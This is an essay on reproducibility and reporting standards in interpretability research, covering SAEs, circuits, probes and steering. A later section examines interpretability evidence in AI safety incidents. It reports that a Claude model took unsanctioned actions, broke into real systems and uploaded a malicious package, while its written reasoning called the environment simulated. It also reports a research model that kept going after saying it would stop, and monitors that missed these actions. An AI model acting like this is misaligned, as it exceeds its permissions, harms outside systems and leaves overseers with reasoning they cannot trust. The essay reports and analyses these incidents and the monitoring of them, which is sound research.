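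Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model but restricted what the SAE could learn. They compared normal SAEs with three restricted versions, mainly on Gemma-2-2B. In the restricted version that performed closest to the normal SAEs, each feature direction started out random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that starting direction.

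| Measure | Normal SAE | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts through features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are less damaging than they look, because the restriction still allows substantial learning. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 along any perpendicular direction. That is a large shift in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where random directions typically have similarities of around 0.02. SAEs with fixed directions did worse, with an explained variance of 0.58 and fact-editing scores of 0.57–0.62. However, they matched the normal SAE's probing accuracy of 0.70 in one setting, so high probing accuracy alone is poor evidence that an SAE has learned meaningful directions.

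Korznikov and colleagues separately tested four SAE types on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When feature frequencies varied realistically, all four explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%.

Researchers need to test a finding across a grid of defensible settings as well as against a random control, because a finding can beat the control without being robust. Each of Makou and colleagues' 75 circuits outperformed 100 random circuits of the same size, but none was the only circuit that could do the task.

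### A grid a small group can afford

The full version of these tests takes a lot of compute. Makou and colleagues' extraction pipeline used about 736 GPU-hours. A much smaller grid of settings can still be useful. In brain imaging, *HCP Multi-Pipeline* (Germani, Fromont and colleagues, 2025) used 24 typical pipelines to create a dataset for studying how analysis choices affect results.

A group studying a circuit could also use 24 specifications. Mahale's results suggest which choices to include. The design below needs only six discovery runs because researchers can apply different metrics and thresholds to the same saved scores.

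| Choice | Options | Needs a new discovery run |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Zero, mean at the same position, another prompt | Yes |
| Discovery method | Attribution patching with and without integrated gradients | Yes |
| Metric | Logit difference, KL divergence | No |
| Size threshold | Two values, both requiring an accurate circuit | No |

Running all 24 combinations is better than changing one setting at a time, which could miss effects that depend on how settings are combined. In Mahale's data, the particular combination of ablation and corruption accounted for 79% of the variance in circuit size.

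Suppose 20 specifications support the claim and 4 don't. The largest share is 83% and the flip rate is 29%, but which four disagree matters more than either number. If all four use zero ablation, the researchers can limit the claim to the other two replacements. If the four have nothing in common, the claim is less secure than it seems from the 83% share. Specifications that crash or find no circuit should stay in the count.

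Bootstrapping takes little extra compute if the software saves a score for each prompt, because researchers can resample the saved scores. For the null test, they can run the main specification on 20 randomized networks, which is just enough to reach p < 0.05 if none of them matches the trained network.

Testing probes takes even less compute, because researchers can collect the activations once and then vary the layer, tokens, scaling and penalty. SAEs take more, because Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on an A100 GPU to train each one, and at that rate 24 would take 288 hours. Researchers could instead train three in 36 hours, two that differ only in their random seed and one with fixed random directions. They could then vary the scoring text and the tokens used for ablation without training any more SAEs.

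## What to report

Other researchers can check a finding or build on it only if they know which settings produced it. Two groups have measured how often papers in the field report these settings, and several others have proposed what papers should report.

### What papers disclose now

Noël read five papers from 2023 to 2026 that ablate single SAE features and measure how much the output changes. None reported dividing the effect by the size of the ablation, though one used a different kind of score. Noël concludes that none reported which token they measured at, but Noël's table lists Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet as using a single hand-picked token.

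An audit like this shows only what researchers wrote, and Noël expects that some of the teams applied these controls without describing them. The omission still matters because nobody can check or repeat a control that a paper doesn't mention.

The other audits looked for the assumptions behind causal claims. When researchers patch a component and the output changes, they usually conclude that the component carries the behavior. This assumes, among other things, that the patch didn't activate a pathway that is normally dormant. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked whether ten papers, including several of the field's best known, stated such assumptions. No paper had a section devoted to them, six discussed them in part, and four didn't state them at all. None of the ten had a test that could have counted against the causal claim, although three had a partial sensitivity analysis. Lin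 and Liu hand-picked the papers, and only one person coded them, so the counts don't show how common these gaps are.

For a second audit, two people coded 30 papers, but they saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue. Lin and Liu emphasize that neither coder found a section on assumptions in any of the 30. This adds little to the first audit, because the coders couldn't tell from an abstract which sections a paper has. The coders also often disagreed. Their agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was only modestly above chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.26). Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements, 19 or 26 of the papers treated a score such as faithfulness as causal evidence without stating the assumptions this requires.

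Audits can be easier to check than this. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) allows partial credit on each item and publishes the passages behind each score. For example, the coding benchmark SWE-bench got half a point for its inference settings because its paper reports the decoding method and the number of attempts, but not the software that ran the open-weights model.

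Good disclosure can be short. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an SAE study of GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, states in one sentence that it averages each feature over the last three tokens of the prompt. It also says that it tested one layer and that its five seeds are too few for a precise estimate.

### Four proposals and what they would catch

Under Noël's four-item protocol, researchers who ablate SAE features should report which tokens they used and how many per feature, divide each effect by the length of the removed vector, drop special tokens and check that explained variance is as expected, and give a range of results across training choices. Noël also suggests showing how much a result depends on a few extreme features. In one comparison, removing one of 240 features cut a ratio of variances from 42.1 to 7.2 but left the ratio of medians unchanged.

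If the first item had been reported, readers could have seen the weakness in the conclusion Noël later withdrew, since each SAE had been measured at different tokens. Jacopin gave a transcoder the wrong input, and checking explained variance would have caught the error because the reconstruction was worse than predicting zero. The protocol would not detect weight centering done by a library when it loads the model.

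The Minimum Reporting Checklist from van der Ben and colleagues lists what to report with scores for feature descriptions: the text, how passages were sampled, the number of independent samples, the describing model's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. An accompanying Stability Check classes scores as unreliable if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5, and a list of top features as unreliable if its overlap with the list from another run is less than twice the overlap expected by chance.

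Together they would have exposed the Pythia rankings that changed with every new sample of passages. But the checklist omits the scoring model, its prompt and the SAE's layer, and it doesn't specify which setting researchers must vary to measure stability. In Apertus, the correlation for simulation scores was 0.93 across paraphrases of the descriptions and −0.05 across samples of passages. Researchers could report only the first number and still satisfy the checklist. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend varying the samples by default, and by that test all four of their metrics fail in both models.

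**Lin and Liu's protocol** has five requirements for papers that make causal claims:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. Number the assumptions and give the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a result that would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

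This protocol could have helped in the dispute over group operations. Stander and colleagues would have had to state which results would count against their coset explanation, and might have noticed that their interventions tested it only weakly. The protocol would not have revealed why scores for the Mary-and-John circuit varied so much, because researchers can list their assumptions without reporting which mean they used for ablation.

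Lan and colleagues propose **continuous public review** to supplement peer review. Researchers would post reproductions, negative results and criticisms on a shared platform and turn recurring lessons into revisable guidelines. The platform would also track how claims depend on each other and alert a claim's followers when one of its assumptions fails. With such alerts, everyone relying on the original deception probe could have learned of Cooney and colleagues' correction to a threshold error in its released code. None of the other proposals would have caught that error. But continuous review works only if someone does the checking, and the platform has no users yet.

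The table compares what researchers would state under each proposal. The last column is based on the example standards that Lan and colleagues offer for discussion.

| Information | Noël | van der Ben and colleagues | Lin and Liu | Lan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version, code and seeds | No | Describing model only | No | Yes |
| Text or prompts | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tokens measured | Yes | No | No | In part |
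| Handling of special tokens | Yes | No | No | No |
| Stability under other settings | Yes | Yes | Only as a test of an assumption | Yes |
| Assumptions behind causal claims | No | No | Yes | In part |
| Steering strength | No | No | No | In part |
| Centering and scaling of activations | No | No | No | No |

None of the four covers how researchers centered or scaled the activations. The six probing standards that Barez and colleagues recommend don't cover it either. Those standards include control tasks, simple probes, causal tests, and results for every layer, seed and data split.

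### Did a reporting standard help biologists?

Lan and colleagues cite a standard from biology as a precedent. Microarrays are chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, but not in objective units (Brazma, 2001). Most measure changes relative to a reference that laboratories rarely standardized, and laboratories also normalized their data in different ways. Brazma and many co-authors therefore proposed the Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME). The FGED Society, the organization behind the standard, lists six critical elements: the raw data, the processed data behind the conclusions, descriptions of the samples, the experimental design, a description of the chip, and the laboratory and data-processing protocols.

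Journals adopted MIAME quickly. According to *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models*, the society persuaded *Nature*, *The Lancet* and *Cell* to require it in 2002. *On the MIAME Standards and Central Repositories of Microarray Data* (Oliver, 2003) announced that another journal would also require it, except for studies that used a microarray only to pick out a few genes for closer work. That journal was less strict about data deposit. By 2009, most scientific journals had adopted the guidelines, according to *Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME)* (Brazma, 2009).

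The evidence on reproducibility is less encouraging. An editorial, *Why Bigger Is Not Yet Better* (2005), said that many studies with large datasets were still too poorly reported to reproduce. *Repeatability of published microarray gene expression analyses* then tested 18 articles from 2005 and 2006 in *Nature Genetics*, the journal that had published the MIAME proposal. Two teams of analysts tried to reproduce one table or figure from each article. They reproduced two, partly reproduced six and could not reproduce ten. Missing data caused most of the failures, and incomplete descriptions of the data or its processing caused most of the smaller discrepancies.

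MIAME may still have helped. The study didn't test articles from before the standard, so the rate might have been even lower without it. But the main causes of failure were omissions of information that MIAME already required, so better enforcement would probably have helped more than a longer list of requirements.

Standardizing the procedure can give much better agreement. *Robust interlaboratory reproducibility of a gene expression signature measurement* found that three laboratories got closely matching results for a set of 70 breast cancer genes when all three followed the same strict procedures. Similarly, if every interpretability team used the same library with the same defaults, their numbers would agree, but they would also share any error in those defaults.

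MIAME also left open which results to publish and in what form, although it called for processing methods. *Comparative meta-analysis of transcriptomic studies in spinal muscular atrophy*, which notes this gap, reanalyzed six studies and found that the original publications named only four of the genes in its top-ten lists, partly because of different rules for selecting genes. This is a reason for interpretability papers to publish the result of every run as well as the settings.

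### An example record

The table shows a record for an invented steering study. It covers the choices that have changed results in real studies, and researchers can take most of the entries directly from their code.

| Entry | Invented example | Can code export it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | An honesty vector raises the share of honest answers from 61% to 78% | No |
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in bfloat16, with identifiers for the exact version of the weights and tokenizer | Yes |
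| Software | Versions of PyTorch, transformers and TransformerLens, and of the study's own code | Yes |
| Loader settings | Original weights, with no folding or centering | Yes |
| Prompt format | The tokenizer's chat template, one BOS token, padding on the left | Yes |
| Reading site | Residual stream after layer 14 (numbered from 0 to 31), before the next normalization | Yes |
| Token rule | Last prompt token, a line break after the marker that opens the model's turn | The token, but not the reason for choosing it |
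| Data for the vector | 300 questions, each with an honest and a dishonest instruction | Yes |
| Means and scales | Difference between the two means over those 300 questions, scaled to length 1, with no other mean subtracted; average activation length of 9.0 on the same prompts, without BOS | Yes |
| Selection | Five layers, three strengths and two token rules, compared on 100 validation questions | Yes, if it logs every run |
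| Strength | 0.4 times the average length, or 3.6, added only at layer 14 and at every answer token | Yes |
| Baselines | No steering, 61%; a prompt asking for honesty, 81%; 100 random vectors of the same length, 57–65% | The scores, but not the reason for choosing these baselines |
| Metric | Share of 400 test questions that a named judge model rates as honest, with refusals and unreadable answers counted as failures | The judge's prompt and version, but not the reasons for the rules |
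| Seeds | Five, with scores from 76% to 80% | Yes |
| Tried and dropped | Averaging over prompt tokens, which reached only 68% on the validation questions; an earlier judge prompt that counted refusals as honest | The scores, but not the reasons |
| Check values | The first test prompt has 46 tokens, and its activation at the reading site has length 8.7 | Yes |

Several entries prevent problems described earlier. The strength entry includes "only at layer 14" because Hong couldn't tell from a paper how many layers it had steered. The average length excludes the BOS token because one massive activation could inflate the average. The check values let another team find a mismatch in seconds instead of after running all 400 questions.

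The entry for dropped settings depends most on the researchers' honesty. A script can log all 30 combinations in the selection step, but not an idea that someone tried in a notebook and deleted. It also can't show why the researchers changed the judge prompt. Changing it because refusals were counted as honest is a correction, but readers should trust the result less if the researchers changed it because the scores were disappointing.

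A record is more useful when researchers also save the data behind it. Luo and colleagues' archive for their steering study contains their preregistered plans, fixed criteria and locked data. It also has saved activations and scripts that recreate several of their tables in under a minute on an ordinary processor, so someone without the model weights can still check the later steps of the analysis. For a probe, researchers would replace the strength entry with the type of probe, its penalty, and the data used to set its threshold.

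### Objections to reporting standards

Checklists can make weak work look careful, and Lan and colleagues themselves warn of a "false sense of rigor". The machine learning conference NeurIPS, for example, asks authors whether their results are reproducible. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) answers "Yes" and explains that it specifies the layers, steering settings and search procedure. A paper that left out half of these details could still answer "Yes". Bai and colleagues also found that yes-or-no items work badly when the evidence is mixed. A record of actual values is harder to fill in carelessly, because readers can compare it with the code. But even a complete and accurate record can describe a badly designed study, so reviewers shouldn't treat completeness as a sign of quality.

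Released code is often the best evidence of what researchers did, but it isn't enough on its own. Using it takes time. Human reviewers in the study by Bai and colleagues needed an average of 2.2 hours per project, even with a fixed list of things to check. Code can also do different things on different machines. In one project, a reviewer criticized an unexplained switch to GPT-2 Medium, which the code made automatically whenever the first model failed to load. Anyone whose computer loaded the first model would have run the same code on a different model, perhaps without noticing. A record of which model ran would have revealed the difference.

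In a similar case, Noël corrected the code that sampled features, but the analysis kept reading the old files, so one comparison used two samples that shared only 7 of 240 features. The code now blocks comparisons between samples with less than 80% overlap. Automatic checks like this can catch errors that a checklist or a quick look at the code would miss.

A third objection is that the field is too young for standards. Lan and colleagues reply that early drafts can show where researchers disagree, and that general methods such as patching and steering will probably last. A standard can also change with its field. MIAME's developers proposed a successor when biologists moved from microarrays to sequencing.

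The objection is stronger against rules about which method to use than against rules about what to report. Lan and colleagues describe an invented audit of a model that detects heart attacks. The auditors reproduce the main results but reject the study because it measures the probability of the label "urgent" instead of the logit difference. Researchers have good reasons to prefer logit difference, but a hospital might reasonably care about the probability. A reporting standard would only require researchers to name their metric, and perhaps to give both numbers. Noël's rule about dividing the effect by the length of the removed vector is open to the same criticism, because the undivided effect is the right measure for some questions.

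Companies can report most entries in the example record without revealing much about a closed model's weights. For example, Anthropic could have given the steering strength in its rhyme-planning study as a multiple of the average activation length, and the layers in its emotion study as fractions of the model's depth. Outsiders still couldn't reproduce either result on Claude, but they could try to replicate it on an open model with far fewer guesses. The NeurIPS guidance doesn't require companies to release code either, and accepts alternatives such as detailed instructions or access to a hosted model.

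## Judging an interpretability claim in a safety argument

AI companies now use interpretability to investigate what their models have done and to look for problems that don't appear in the models' written reasoning. An unreported choice of layer or token can therefore affect how outsiders judge a model's safety.

On December 3, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to understand neural networks completely to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team is therefore working on monitors that inspect activations directly.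 It also helps investigate incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 test runs (*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, Anthropic, 2026).

### Did Claude know the internet was real?

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

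In its written reasoning, the model mostly called its surroundings a simulation. Anthropic at first took this as the model's real belief, then used two interpretability tools to look for unwritten doubts. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles an SAE but uses text in place of feature strengths. Anthropic explains that one part describes an activation in words, and another tries to recover the activation from those words alone. The template lens (T-lens) measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word in a collection of text.

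The T-lens showed words such as "probably" slightly elevated at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The model referred to a simulation in 234 actions. For 44 of them (19%), the NLA's descriptions suggested that the environment was real, although nothing in the nearby text did. The table shows how much Anthropic reports about these analyses.

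| Choice | Stated | Not stated |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Nothing | The layer each tool read |
| Tokens | Sentences or actions that mention a simulation, without nearby text that could explain the NLA result | The number of positions, and how the analysis treated special tokens |
| Centering and scaling | Nothing | Whether the T-lens subtracts a general mean |
| Baseline | The average activation before a word | The collection of text behind that average |
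| Control | A matched control for the T-lens | How the control was matched, and any control for the 44 actions |

The missing control for the 44 actions is the omission most likely to change the conclusion. Anthropic warns that NLAs can produce made-up descriptions. The model was reading pages from the real internet, so a description such as "a real Stripe Checkout page loaded" may reflect the page rather than the model's belief. Anthropic could run the same NLA on simulated tests that the model correctly called simulated. If about 19% of the actions in those tests also gave a "real" signal, the original result would be no evidence of hidden doubt, but if only 2% did, the evidence would be much stronger.

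The T-lens result has a control, but readers can't tell how precise the result is. With 500 independent positions in each group, the gap between 11.6% and 8.2% would be 1.8 standard errors, which could be chance. With 5,000, it would be 5.7 standard errors. Neighboring tokens aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is larger than this calculation suggests.

These gaps matter less than they might, because Anthropic calls the interpretability results inconclusive on their own and "sensitive to implementation details". Its main conclusion, that Mythos 5 reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, rests on other evidence. When separate copies of the model saw each tool output from the incident in isolation, they judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said the systems were real for only 1% of its actions. This conclusion would stand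 without the interpretability results, but there would be less reason to think the model privately doubted what it wrote.

Anthropic was more careful about which tokens it scored when it tested whether its cybersecurity classifiers would have stopped the attacks. The classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. Anthropic therefore also collected probe scores for the model's actions alone, and each classifier still flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, so the flags didn't depend only on the prompt. This result doesn't show how often the classifiers would flag legitimate security work, and Anthropic leaves the classifiers out of its security tests because they flag so much.

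### Finding a signal and finding none

Another incident involved an unreleased research model. Anthropic found no evidence in the activations during the model's written reasoning that it was hiding doubts, except at one point in the transcript where the NLA's output consistently suggested rationalization. A failure to find evidence is more vulnerable to a poor choice of layer or tokens than a claim to have found a direction that works on new data.

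If a researcher trains a deception probe on the wrong layer, it will probably fail on new data, and the researcher will notice. Success on new data therefore supports the probe's settings as well as the direction it found, provided the researcher didn't use that data to choose the settings. But if the claim is "we found no sign of deception", using the wrong layer would produce the same result, so the researcher would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

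Averaging over tokens can hide a very strong signal. Suppose deception raises a probe's score by 5 standard deviations at one token in a 100-token answer and has no effect elsewhere. At that token, the probe separates deceptive from honest answers almost perfectly. Averaged over the answer, the increase is only 0.05. If the tokens vary independently, the average has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the AUROC falls to about 0.64. A filter that drops that token would remove the signal.

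Better token handling has already helped reveal more. The Jacobian lens, which is used to read concepts at a model's intermediate layers, averages gradients over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their new version groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. It also computes gradients in a better way and filters out spurious words. In preliminary tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, so failing to find a step with the old lens was weaker evidence of its absence than it seemed.

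The same problem affects monitors that read text. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when its input included the model's reasoning, which led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Researchers can strengthen a negative result by showing that the same method finds a known case. They could train a model to deceive, then run the analysis on it with the same layer, tokens and threshold. Finding no deception in another model is stronger evidence if the analysis catches 95% of the planted cases than if it catches 20%. Planted deception may look different from deception that arises in ordinary training, so a method that catches most planted cases could still miss the other kind.

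The number of examples matters too. Anthropic asked the research model 300 times whether it would continue if it knew its target was real. In 225 answers the model indicated that it would not, but in 210 of those it continued with its task anyway. Ten of the 210 showed stable signs of rationalization, which Anthropic defined as at least 10 tokens with such signs in at least 3 of 5 NLA samples. Anthropic found no reliable signal in a control group of answers in which the model acknowledged that the targets were real and stopped. If that group was the remaining 15 answers, it would have a 48% chance of containing no cases even with rationalization equally common in both groups. The group would need about 62 answers for a 95% chance of containing at least one.

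### What METR could check

Interpretability seems to have played little part in Anthropic's broader case that its models were safe enough. The misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues for eight main claims, and none of the section's headings is about interpretability. The closest claim is that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely "given our alignment assessment", and such assessments can include interpretability.

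METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that, as a best guess, the risk of catastrophe was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, a reason that doesn't depend on reading activations. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

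The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They could check whether the argument followed from the evidence and read examples missing from the public version. Those examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside. But a reviewer can't rerun a monitor or try another layer using only a written report. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, although it made no redactions and the conclusions didn't change.

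METR had much better access when it wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, and saw extensive non-public data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

For the security incidents, Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide-ranging access, including to transcripts and employees. The description of this access doesn't mention activations, which METR would need to test whether the NLA results hold at other layers. The published Mythos 5 transcript alone isn't enough to repeat the interpretability analysis.

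### What EU law asks for

Mahale calls interpretability the obvious source of evidence for the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. But the provisions Mahale quotes, from the consolidated text of July 27, 2026, require less than this implies.

| Provision | What it asks for | A plausible answer without interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Annex IV, point 2(b) | "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" | The system's design, its training objective and the main choices behind them |
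| Annex IV, point 2(e) | An assessment of technical measures "to facilitate the interpretation of the outputs" | An assessment of confidence scores, instructions and worked examples for users |
| Article 86(1) | "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in certain decisions and the main elements of the decision | How staff used the system's score, and which facts decided the case |

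The quoted wording doesn't mention a model's internal computations, so these duties don't appear to require evidence from circuits, probes or SAE features. A company could still submit such evidence, but it would then have to be reliable. For example, a lender that used attribution scores to explain why it refused a loan should state which baseline it used, because another baseline could make a different fact look decisive.

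Mahale proposes a test, which isn't part of the Act, for deciding whether such evidence is good enough to file. The most common claim must account for at least 80%, 90% or 95% of the specifications, depending on how much disagreement the reviewer will tolerate. In Mahale's study of GPT-2 small, the most common circuit claim accounted for only 41%. The simplest statement for a person affected by a decision had just two possible versions, and even there the more common one accounted for only 73%.

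### When a useful tool is enough

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on safety problems. They measure progress with proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for the problem they care about. They recommend starting with simple methods such as prompting, probing or reading the model's reasoning, and adding complexity only when these fail. On this view, a monitor that reliably catches sabotage is worth using even if nobody can explain the mechanism behind it.

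Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) have some evidence of this kind. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that AI agents using NLAs did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues, however, that understanding the mechanism can make it much easier to work out what is going on. That would help most when a monitor fails and its users need to know why.

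Researchers need to disclose less about their preprocessing if they run a good practical test. Suppose a team fixes a probe's layer, tokens, scaling and threshold, then tests it on new data resembling its intended use and compares it with simpler methods. Someone deciding whether to use that probe doesn't need to know why the chosen layer works or how every other layer performed. They still need to know the exact settings required to run the same probe, its false-positive rate, and whether the test data influenced any choice.

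The test is much weaker evidence about a new model, where the same layer may no longer work. It also can't replace disclosure when nobody knows the right answer. NLAs may help auditors find a problem that researchers planted, but that doesn't show how often NLAs wrongly suggest that a model knows its environment is real. If a company claims that a model lacks a deceptive mechanism, success at detecting other models' lies is only indirect evidence.

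### Questions to ask about a claim

A reader can check a claim in five steps:

1. Restate it so that a result could contradict it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies don't make structured claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. "The model may have had doubts" is hard to test. "The NLA suggests a real environment more often in these 234 actions than in tests that really were simulated" is much easier.
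2. Find the choices it depends on, using something like the example record in the previous section. For a claim about Mythos 5's doubts, the most important are the layer, the tokens, the comparison text and the rule for counting a signal.
3. Ask for the range of results across defensible settings. If Anthropic also reported its rationalization counts for 2 of 5 and 4 of 5 samples, readers could see how much the 3-of-5 rule matters.
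4. Ask for a control that fits the claim. If researchers say they found a signal, they should look for it where it ought to be absent, or compare a steering vector with random ones. If they say they found nothing, they should show that the same method detects a known case.
5. Match the demand to the stakes. One analysis at one layer is enough to suggest what to investigate next. If it supports a public account of an incident, as the NLA results do, researchers should also report the settings and a control. If a company wants to release a model or remove another safeguard because its activations look safe, outside reviewers should be able to rerun the analysis with settings of their own.
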